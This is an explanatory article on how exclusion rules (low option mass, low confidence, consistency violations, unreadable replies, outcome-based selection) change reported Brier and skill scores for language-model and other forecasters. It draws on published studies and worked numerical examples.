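# Selective reporting in forecast evaluation: how excluding cases where a model's probabilities look unreliable changes its reported skill

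## Forecast scores and the signs that a model's probability is unreliable

Forecast evaluation compares stated probabilities with what later happened and produces a score. The forecaster may be a meteorologist, a panel of experts, a statistical model or, in much recent work, a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The score depends on which forecasts are included, and evaluators often leave out replies that their software could not read, questions without a clear answer, or forecasts that look doubtful based on the model's own probabilities. A rule for leaving cases out is an exclusion rule, or filter. The filtered score covers the cases that pass the filter, the unfiltered score covers all eligible cases, and coverage is the share of eligible cases that pass. If a publication gives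 only the filtered score, readers cannot tell how much of the model's apparent skill comes from the filter.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N yes-or-no events it is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

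$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. Monday's forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, Tuesday's scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.20. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. Excluding Tuesday's forecast would lower the forecaster's score to 0.04.

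Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting that probability gives forecasters their best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from exaggerating to 0.9, and 0.30 from claiming certainty. If the score used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the same forecaster would do best by claiming certainty, with an expected score of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for the honest report.

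A Brier score on its own is hard to read, because some sets of questions are easier than others. If it rains on 10% of days, a constant forecast of 0.1 scores 0.09 without any knowledge of a particular day. The skill score therefore sets the forecaster's score against that of a stated reference forecast:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{reference}}}$$

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse. (Unlike the Brier score, the skill score is not quite proper, though it is nearly so in large samples.) The choice of reference can change the score considerably. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six language models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.186. A constant forecast at the base rate, the share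 of those questions that resolved "yes", scored 0.216, so the model's skill was about 14%. With a constant forecast of 0.5 as the reference, it would be about 26%.

### Two ways to get a probability from a language model

One way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a number, which forecasting studies typically do, according to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). If the model's reply contains "I estimate a 20% chance", the forecast is 0.2.

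The other way is to read the probabilities from which the model draws its words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Some vendors let users retrieve the logarithms of these probabilities, or logprobs, for at least some tokens; *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek. An evaluator can then ask a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer should begin. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) did this with statements of common sense in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They discarded all other tokens and rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one. They could get the whole distribution for open-weight models, but only the top 20 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For Gemini, Claude 3, Mistral-Large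 and GPT-5, they had to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

The two methods need not agree. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and stated confidence of five open models on four datasets fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the stated confidence or the token probability looked better calibrated. A model's probability therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it, even before anyone excludes any cases.

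A method from January 2025 combines the two. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, an industry paper from the London firm Serendipity AI, ask the model for a number but take into account all the numbers it might have printed. Their forecast is a weighted average of these candidates, and their measure of uncertainty is the weighted standard deviation:

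$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i e^{w_i} P_i}{\sum_i e^{w_i}} \qquad\qquad \hat{U} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i e^{w_i}\,(P_i - \hat{P})^2}{\sum_i e^{w_i}}}$$

Here P_i is a candidate answer, such as 20% or 35%, and w_i is the logprob of the token that represents it, so e to the power w_i is that token's probability. An answer gets more weight if the model was more likely to print it. If the likely answers lie close together, Û is small.

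Soru and Marshall tested the method on events that their own system generated in February 2024 and they checked in October. On a test set of 72 events, it had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone and 0.250 for chance. The paper reports a 19% improvement over GPT-4o, but its scores imply 21%. The result is weak evidence about the effect of averaging, because the full system also had a news search, trend data and a calibration step that GPT-4o alone lacked, and 72 events is a small sample.

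### What renormalisation hides

Both of Soru and Marshall's formulas divide by the option mass, which is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted answers at the point where the evaluator reads its answer. This division, called renormalisation, rescales the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they sum to one and discards all other probability. It changes almost nothing when the option mass is close to one, but when the option mass is tiny, the rescaled probabilities don't show it. The numbers below are invented.

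| Candidate answer | Token probability, case A | Token probability, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.0007 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Option mass | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Forecast after renormalisation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In case A, the model is about to print a forecast, most likely 90%. In case B, there is a 99.9% chance that its next token is something else, such as the word "The", the start of a refusal, or the answer to another question in the prompt. The two forecasts and their uncertainties are still identical, because the formulas use only the ratios between candidates. Real cases can be more extreme than this invented one. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt on which five permitted forecasts had a total probability of about five trillionths.

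The rescaling also magnifies any measurement error. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proves a limit on the resulting error. Let m be a lower bound on the probability mass on the declared answers, and let e be the combined error from sorting phrases under the wrong answer and from miscalculating their probabilities. If e is smaller than m, the rescaled probabilities are off by at most 2e/m, summed over the answers. When e is 0.03, this limit is 0.075 for a mass of 0.80 and 0.30 for a mass of 0.20. At a mass of 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee unless the error is below 0.001.

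Evaluators can instead record the missing probability. Dixon reports it separately as a diagnostic, and *Certain but not Probable?* adds an "other" category for probability not assigned to the listed tokens.

### Signs of an unreliable probability

Low option mass is one of three signs, all internal to the model, that an evaluator might use to exclude a case. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute it before the event happens. Guo and colleagues add up the probabilities of the permitted answers' distinct first tokens and call it collapse when the median over a set of prompts falls below 0.5. A filter would apply a threshold like this to each case. High mass shows only that the model is likely to give one of the permitted answers, not that its probability for each one is reliable. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026)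 reads forecasts from two answer labels, A and B, and reports that swapping which label stood for "true" shifted the probability so much that the study had to assign the labels at random.

Low confidence can mean several things: a forecast near 0.5, a large spread among candidate answers (as measured by Soru and Marshall's Û, for example), or a low stated probability that an answer is correct. Low confidence and low option mass identify different cases. Case B in the table, for instance, would pass any confidence filter. Low confidence is also not always a fault, since 0.5 is the right forecast for a fair coin. A filter that removes forecasts near 0.5 removes some poorly informed forecasts and some good forecasts of uncertain events, and both kinds receive poor Brier scores.

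The remaining sign is a consistency violation, a set of forecasts that cannot all be right as probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. The classical way to show the error is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however events turn out. In a version from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. It should then be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, that together return exactly 1.00.

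Paleka and colleagues check ten logical rules of this sort. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Small violations are common, so the checks need a tolerance. They measure each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by trading against the forecasts, and set the threshold at about 0.01, which is the violation when an event and its negation are given probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold. The measure is stricter near the extremes. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.1, but the violation is nearly six times as large.

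Paleka and colleagues use these checks to grade forecasters overall, not to discard individual forecasts. Unlike the other signs, a consistency violation proves that at least one forecast in a set is wrong without showing which, so an evaluator using it as a filter must drop the whole set or guess which forecast to drop. A model that answered 0.5 to every question and its negation would always pass the negation check.

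### Exclusions based on the question or the outcome

Some exclusions depend only on the question, not on the model's probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) excludes questions with no clear answer from its dataset of 8,041 forecasting questions drawn from the news. Other questions may have leaked, meaning that the model could have seen the answer in training. Li and colleagues set aside markets that resolved in the first half of 2025 as a buffer around the models' training cutoffs, and Soru and Marshall discarded events that turned out to have already happened when the system made its forecast. Such rules can make a test easier or harder, but they remove the same cases for every forecaster. All forecasters are then scored on a matched subset, and no model gains a special advantage from dropping cases where its own probabilities look unreliable.

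Excluding forecasts because of their outcomes is far more dangerous. Dropping Tuesday from the rain example because the forecast did badly that day follows a rule that would make almost any forecaster look good, and nobody could apply that rule to a forecast whose outcome is still unknown. Such exclusions can be defensible at the level of a whole study. When Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency goes with accuracy, they left out every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. They stated this rule and explained that very weak models would have made their hypothesis look better than it deserved.

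Unreadable replies are harder to attribute than low option mass, because the model, the evaluator's software or the connection between them can be the cause. They aren't always rare. In the study by Li and colleagues, parse failures left Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,152 scored questions, while most of the other models had 1,502. Li and colleagues compared pairs of models only on questions that both had answered.

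### What a reported score may be meant to estimate

Whether an exclusion is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure, because scores with different exclusions can all be correct estimates of different things. Suppose a system is given 100 questions. On 20 of them, the evaluator's software finds no usable probability. On another 30, the system gives no answer because its confidence is low, but a log records the forecast it would have given. It answers the other 50. Its Brier score might be 0.12 on the 50 answered questions, 0.16 on the 80 with a usable probability, and 0.18 on all 100 if the evaluator assigns a fallback forecast of 0.5 to the 20 questions without one.

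The score of 0.16 estimates accuracy when the readout works. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned, since a failed readout is a measurement fault that a better prompt may fix. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, argues that counting unreadable replies as errors is conservative but mixes up the ability to classify documents with the ability to follow formatting instructions. Of 38,377 documents, gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable reply on 9 and Mistral 7B on 2,771, and removing those replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) likewise tracks badly formatted replies separately from the model's choice of answer in tests where every option is wrong. The weakness of excluding failed readouts is that it assumes the failures are unrelated to difficulty. *When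 Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, acknowledges that this assumption may be false and reports a second figure that counts every invalid reply as a failure.

The score of 0.12 estimates accuracy when the system chooses to answer. This is the right quantity for a hospital or a trading desk that can pass declined questions to a person. This arrangement, called selective prediction, is judged by the system's error on the cases it answers together with its coverage, the share of cases it answers, since a system that answers only the easiest question in a hundred can have an excellent score. Some tests include abstention in their rules. One scheme in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and minus 1/(N − 1) for an error on a question with N choices, so blind guessing earns zero on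 average, the same as abstaining. The filtered score describes what users will receive if the deployed system withholds low-confidence forecasts, but not if the evaluator removes them afterwards and the system keeps issuing them.

The score of 0.18 estimates accuracy on every question asked. Anyone who must act on each question, or who is comparing a model with people who had to answer everything, needs this score, but it depends on how the evaluator scores unanswered questions. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) let language-model agents decide which of 330 questions about world events to forecast. It scored each question from −1 for a confident wrong answer to 1 for a confident right one, with zero if the agent made no forecast. One model, Qwen3.6 Plus, made forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions. On that scale, making no forecast scores higher than making a bad one, and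 several models ended up below zero.

Excluding invalid replies sometimes barely changes a model's score. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, excludes unreadable replies and notes that counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test on the Chinese fortune-telling system Bazi, the choice changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.8-Max is third when invalid replies count as wrong and first when they are excluded. The study uses the ranking that counts them as wrong as its main result, because the other ranking depends on which requests happened to go through.

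## Theory: how leaving out cases changes a score

How far an exclusion moves a mean score depends on two quantities: the share of cases it removes, and the gap between the forecaster's scores on the removed cases and on the kept ones. Let c be the coverage, K the mean score on the kept cases and R the mean score on the removed cases. The unfiltered score U is then a weighted average:

$$U = cK + (1-c)R$$

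Subtracting K from both sides gives the improvement due to the filter:

$$U - K = (1-c)(R-K)$$

If the rule removes any cases, 1 − c is positive, and the filtered score is better than the unfiltered score exactly when the removed cases score worse on average than the kept ones. This holds for any score that is a mean over cases and for any rule, even one that has nothing to do with how reliable the probabilities look.

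An improvement after filtering doesn't show that the removed forecasts were unreliable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, and its 50% forecasts come true half the time. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. If the forecaster makes equal numbers of each, its expected score is 0.17 before filtering. A confidence filter that drops the 50% forecasts improves the score to 0.09, even though those forecasts were calibrated.

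### A filtered model against an unfiltered crowd

Suppose a language model and a crowd of human forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and a filter based on the model's probabilities keeps 70 of the questions. All the numbers are invented.

| | Kept (70) | Removed (30) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's Brier score | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.182 |
| Crowd's Brier score | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.144 |
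| Share resolving "yes" (base rate) | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at that base rate | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.2059 |

The filter improves the model's score from 0.182 to 0.14, and the identity gives the same difference: 0.3 × (0.28 − 0.14) = 0.042. A reader who knows only the filtered score and the coverage can't calculate the unfiltered score. Brier scores lie between 0 and 1, so depending on the 30 removed questions, the unfiltered score could be anywhere from 0.098 to 0.398.

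The crowd scores better than the model on both the kept questions (0.12 against 0.14) and the removed questions (0.20 against 0.28). But if a publication compares the model's filtered score of 0.14 with the crowd's overall score of 0.144, the model appears better, because the 30 harder questions count only towards the crowd's score. This reversal occurs whenever the crowd's lead on the kept questions is smaller than the amount by which the removed questions worsen its overall score. Here the lead is 0.02, and the removed questions worsen the crowd's score by 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.024.

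Scoring both forecasters on the same questions fixes this problem. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a software package for scoring forecasts such as those of COVID-19 cases and deaths, warns that raw scores aren't directly comparable when some forecasts are missing. For each pair of models, the package instead computes the ratio of their mean scores on the forecasts both made. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios. The paper advises comparing only models that made at least half of the forecasts, since two models with no forecasts in common can't be compared directly. For the model and the crowd above, the ratio would be 0.14/0.12, or 1.17, on the kept questions and 1.26 on all 100, so the crowd is ahead in both cases.

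Scoring the model and the crowd on the same 70 questions doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the model's own probabilities determined which questions were kept. The crowd's lead is 0.02 on those questions and 0.038 on all 100. With slightly different numbers, the winner would change too. If the crowd had scored 0.15 on the kept questions and still 0.20 on the removed ones, the model would win on the matched subset, 0.14 to 0.15, and lose on all 100 questions, 0.182 to 0.165. Both results would be correct, but the first would cover only the questions where the model is confident. The scoringutils paper recommends counting each model's available forecasts before scoring, because missing forecasts can affect the evaluation if they are related to performance. In its example data, one model has 119 forecasts of deaths and the other three have 128 each.

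### The reference forecast changes too

A skill score is a ratio, so filtering out questions can change its denominator as well as its numerator. In the example, 20% of the kept questions resolved "yes", which made them easier for anyone who knew that "no" was the usual answer. The table gives three skill scores for the model and the same calculation for the crowd.

| Forecaster's score from | Reference score from | Model's skill | Crowd's skill |
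|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | All 100 questions (0.2059) | 0.116 | 0.301 |
| Kept questions | All 100 questions (0.2059) | 0.320 | 0.417 |
| Kept questions | Kept questions (0.16) | 0.125 | 0.250 |

In the middle row, the model's skill nearly triples and exceeds the crowd's unfiltered 0.301. Almost all of that gain comes from the mismatch between numerator and denominator, because with the kept questions' own reference the model's skill is 0.125, barely better than without the filter. A forecaster who answered 20% to every kept question, and knew nothing else about any of them, would score 0.16 and have a skill of 0.22 by the middle row's calculation. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, reserves the word skill for accuracy that comes purely from the "smarts" of the forecasting system, which rules out calling that 0.22 skill.

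A compromise is to keep the constant forecast at 29% but score it only on the kept questions, the same ones used to score the model. The constant forecast then scores 0.168, and the model's skill is 0.17. This suits an evaluator who thinks nobody could have known beforehand that the kept questions had a lower base rate.

Meteorologists ran into this problem when they pooled forecasts for places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond the local long-run averages, so the skill should be zero. Daily temperatures vary around a mean of α on one island and −α on the other, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each island, with forecasts drawn at random from the island's own climate. When they calculated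 skill the usual way, by pooling the islands and using a reference of 50%, it grew steadily as α increased. At α = 1, for example, the event has a probability of 84% on one island and 16% on the other. Forecasting those probabilities every day gives a Brier score of about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the reference, which is an apparent skill of nearly a half.

The effect also appears in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation across the United States using the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts on which random forecasting earns zero. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results.

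They propose two ways to allow for differing base rates in the Brier skill score. The first keeps the overall Brier score but replaces the pooled reference with the average of each group's own reference, weighted by group size. If the kept and removed questions are the two groups, that reference is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.187, and the model's skill on all 100 questions falls from 0.116 to 0.03. The second calculates skill separately for each group and averages the results, again weighted by group size. The model's skill is 0.125 on the kept questions and −0.12 on the removed ones, so the average is 0.05. The first method gives a lower figure because it puts more weight on the group with the larger reference score, here the removed questions.

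Whether 0.03 and 0.05 are fairer scores than 0.116 depends on who knew which group a question belonged to. Islanders know which island they live on, so a forecaster deserves no credit for telling the islands apart. But a language model that works out for itself which questions will probably resolve "no" has done some real forecasting, and a reference forecast that already includes this information is a severe standard to judge it against. The objection to the 0.32 is much simpler, which is that its numerator and denominator are calculated from different questions. Hamill and Juras recommend confirming that the base-rate forecast scores zero under the same calculation before trusting a skill score, and this check would catch the error.

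### Scoring the filter and the fallback as one system

Someone who has to act on all 100 questions needs a forecast for the removed 30 as well. If a fallback forecast takes their place and scores F on them, the combined system scores

$$U_{\text{system}} = cK + (1-c)F$$

With a constant 0.5 as the fallback, the system in the example scores 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.173. This can be compared fairly with the crowd's score of 0.144, which is better, because both cover the same 100 questions. The system also scores slightly better than the unfiltered model, which scores 0.182. The filter helps here because the model's forecasts on the removed questions scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from a constant 0.5.

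The combined score is a stricter test of a filter than the filtered score, because it improves only if the removed forecasts are worse than their replacements, rather than worse than the forecasts that were kept. The calibrated forecaster with the 90% and 50% forecasts gains nothing on the combined score, since the fallback for each removed 50% forecast is also 50%.

The choice of fallback also affects the score. A constant forecast at the overall base rate of 29% would score 0.294 on the removed questions, because half of them resolved "yes". The combined score would then be 0.186, worse than with no filter, even though the base rate seems better informed than 0.5. An evaluator who sees this result and switches to 0.5 has used the outcomes to choose the fallback, so the rule has to be set before the questions resolve.

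Other forecasters' predictions can also serve as a fallback. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), a study that combines computational models with human judgement, tries a "defer to the crowd" approach, which uses other predictions of the same target to fill each gap. It also tries a "complete case" approach, which fills no gaps and includes only models with a forecast for every target so far. If the crowd's forecasts replaced the model's on the 30 removed questions in the example, the combined score would be 0.158. That would still be worse than the crowd's 0.144, and the whole difference would come from the 70 questions where the model's forecasts remained.

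### Rules that use forecasts and rules that use outcomes

The arithmetic so far is the same for every exclusion rule, but what we can infer from a filtered score about future forecasts depends on whether the rule excludes cases based on the forecasts or the outcomes. For example, if a rule keeps only the questions that resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 100% to everything gets a perfect score.

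*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies a milder and very common form of this, in which the public judges forecasters only after a disaster. Always predicting disaster then becomes a good strategy, which is the dilemma of the title. In 2011, for example, Italian prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

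Their simulation shows how strong the effect can be. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and makes the best possible forecast from it. The "unconditional" forecaster always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, a large error given that the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error and continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity. Lower is better for both.

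| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst on all cases but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes, because an outcome usually gets into the top 5% partly by luck. The perfect forecaster can't predict that luck, so its forecasts look too low on those cases, while the extremist's constant error happens to make up the difference. The reversal disappears when the unpredictable part of the outcome is small enough, because luck then has little effect on which cases are selected. Selecting cases by outcome should therefore distort scores most on questions about politics or the economy, where outcomes are hard to predict.

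The same selection rewards dishonest forecasts. As Lerch and colleagues explain, if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the score stops being proper, and the best report becomes the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, where "yes" cases have weight w₁ and "no" cases weight w₀, the report with the best expected Brier score is

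$$q = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}$$

If an evaluator keeps every event that happened but only a quarter of those that didn't, a forecaster who believes an event is 20% likely does best by reporting 0.2/(0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8), which is 50%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how such selection happens in business without anyone planning it. When a shop runs out of strawberries by midday, the managers ask whether the demand forecast was any good. A forecaster who expects questions only on such days has a reason to exaggerate the chance of extreme demand.

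Instead of dropping cases, evaluators who care about extremes can keep them all and weight the score so that it counts only the part of each forecast that concerns high values. Using one such score, a weighted version of the CRPS, Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster ranked first again at 0.018, with the unconditional forecaster at 0.019 and the extremist at 0.575.

Selecting cases by their forecast is safer because calibrated forecasts stay calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens 70% of the time, and this remains true if an evaluator keeps only those cases. Lerch and colleagues conclude that dividing cases by forecast is unproblematic and that dividing them by outcome should be avoided. Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, reach a similar conclusion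 for ensembles, which are sets of simulated outcomes that weather centres issue in place of a single prediction. One check on an ensemble, the rank histogram, counts how often the observed value falls in each position among the sorted members. For a reliable ensemble, every position should come up equally often. Bellier and colleagues show that dividing cases by the observed value makes the histogram clearly uneven even when the forecasts are calibrated.

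Grouping cases by forecast can produce artefacts. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, explain that a reliable ensemble gives a flat histogram in every group if the evaluator groups cases by outside information available at forecast time, such as recent observations or a separate forecast. The histograms are no longer flat if the evaluator groups cases by a property of the ensemble itself, such as its mean. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* likewise concludes that the grouping alone can make an ensemble look inconsistent with the observations. This happens because an ensemble with an unusually high mean often got there partly by chance, when its few members happened to come out high, and that chance doesn't affect the observed value.

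Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, tested the effect of ensemble size on 200,000 simulated cases that were perfectly reliable by construction. With 250 ensemble members, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. With 51 members, high forecast probabilities were too high and low ones too low, and the distortion was larger with 11. It disappeared when they grouped the cases by the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

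The same thing should happen to language models whenever an evaluator estimates a probability by asking a question repeatedly and counting the answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did for some models. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are perfectly reliable and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator asks each question 10 times and keeps the case if exactly 9 answers are "yes". The events in those cases happen 83% of the time, not 90%, because some of the 9-out-of-10 results came by chance from a lower underlying probability. The expected Brier score for those cases is 0.143, compared with 0.09 for calibrated 90% forecasts. With 90 "yes" answers out of 100, the events would happen 89% of the time. Filtering by confidence when there are few samples therefore makes a reliable model look overconfident on the cases that are kept.

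Forecast-based rules can still reward dishonest forecasts, even though they don't affect calibration. Suppose a filter drops all forecasts from 30% to 70%, and a forecaster with a mean score of 0.14 on the kept cases believes that an event is 75% likely. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1875, which would make the mean worse. Reporting 70% removes the case. A language model isn't rewarded for doing this if nobody trains it on the filtered score, but a developer who picks among model versions by that score will favour versions that shift forecasts into the excluded range in this way.

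### When the kept cases can stand for the rest

Rules based on forecast-time information can still leave cases that differ from the others. Statisticians describe this with Donald Rubin's 1976 classification of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of going missing, as when a server drops one request in ten regardless of content. The filtered score then estimates the unfiltered score without bias. Data are missing at random, a weaker condition, if the chance of going missing depends only on what the evaluator can see for every case. If software loses half of the long questions and none of the short ones, and the loss is otherwise random, the evaluator can count each remaining long question twice to correct the score. Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself even after such adjustments, as when an evaluator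 deletes forecasts because they did badly.

The example clearly fails the strictest condition. The "yes" share is 20% among the kept questions and 50% among the removed ones. If the filter had picked questions at random, a gap of this size would be about three standard errors from zero. Filters on confidence will usually fail this condition, since they are designed to remove cases that differ from the rest.

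Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, apply Rubin's framework to estimate the score a system that may decline to answer would have had if it had been forced to answer everything. This corresponds to the unfiltered score when nobody logged the withheld forecasts. They show that the score on answered cases represents it only if the abstentions are completely random, a condition they call unrealistic. Recovering it under the weaker condition, that the decision to abstain depends on the answer only through the question, requires that the test questions be independent of the training data and that every question have some chance of getting an answer.

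A fixed threshold violates the second requirement. If a system declines every question on which its confidence is below 0.8, its answered cases give no direct evidence about how it would perform on the declined ones, and it could do as badly there as the scoring rule allows. Brier scores are bounded, so the unfiltered score in the example could range only from 0.098 to 0.398.

Experiments by Choe and colleagues show how misleading scores on answered cases can be. In one, two image classifiers were the same underlying model with different confidence thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5. The classifier with the 0.8 threshold had an answer rate 20 percentage points lower, and its Brier score on the images it answered was 0.06 better (in the version they use, higher is better). If both had answered every image, their scores would have been identical. In a simulation with two different classifiers, the true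 accuracies were 0.86 and 0.74, but the accuracies on answered cases were 0.86 and 0.81, so abstention hid more than half of the gap.

Choe and colleagues estimate the missing scores by combining a model of how the score depends on the question with a model of how likely the system is to answer it. In 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 cases each, the method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true value about 5% of the time, as expected, as long as both models were flexible. Predicting the missing scores from the answered cases alone gave intervals that missed at least 64% of the time. For the two image classifiers, whose true difference was zero, the combined method gave an interval from −0.005 to 0.018. That result is encouraging but not a guarantee, because those classifiers used fixed thresholds, which violate the method's assumptions.

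The simplest lesson from this work for forecasting is to answer some of the removed questions anyway. If the system in the example revealed its forecasts on 6 of the 30 removed questions, chosen at random, each would count as five. The estimate would be unbiased but imprecise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 between questions, the mean over 6 questions has a standard error of about 0.10, which adds 0.03 to the uncertainty of the overall score. An evaluator who has logged all the forecasts can score the removed ones directly instead.

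### Rules tuned on the test results

A confidence threshold uses only information available at forecast time. But if the evaluator tries several thresholds and reports the one with the best score, the choice of cases also depends on the outcomes, and some of the reported improvement is due to chance.

Suppose ten filters are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The one with the best measured score will look, on average, 1.54 standard errors better than it is. The figure is 0.56 for two filters, 1.87 for twenty, and 2.51 for a hundred. If Brier scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean over 70 questions has a standard error of 0.024, and the best of ten filters looks about 0.037 better than it is by luck. That is nearly as large as the 0.042 by which the filter improved the model's score in the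 example, and larger than the crowd's lead of 0.02 on the kept questions.

Independent errors would require ten separate sets of 70 questions. With only 100 questions in total, the kept sets overlap, and luck on the shared questions affects all the filters alike. If each of the ten filters keeps 70 of the 100 at random, two of them share 49 questions on average, and the correlation between their scores is 49/70, or 0.7. Only the unshared part of the error can make one filter score better than another, so the best filter's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − 0.7), falling from 1.54 standard errors to 0.84. That is 0.020 Brier points, still as large as the crowd's lead.

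Neighbouring thresholds on one confidence measure overlap even more. The scores from a threshold that keeps 70 questions and a slightly looser one that keeps 75 have a correlation of about 0.97, so switching between them improves the score by almost nothing through chance. Searching a wide range of thresholds is riskier because the strict ones leave few questions. With only 10 questions, the standard error is 0.063, and a lucky score can easily beat the more reliable scores at higher coverage.

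Readers can allow for this only if they know how many exclusion rules the evaluator tried. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about backtests, which test an investment strategy on past prices. Analysts rarely report how many versions of a strategy they tried, so investors can't judge how much of an impressive backtest is due to the search. Simulations by psychologists show that flexible exclusions also raise the rate of false positives in experiments. The same problem could affect the selective results that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 for a language-model forecaster.

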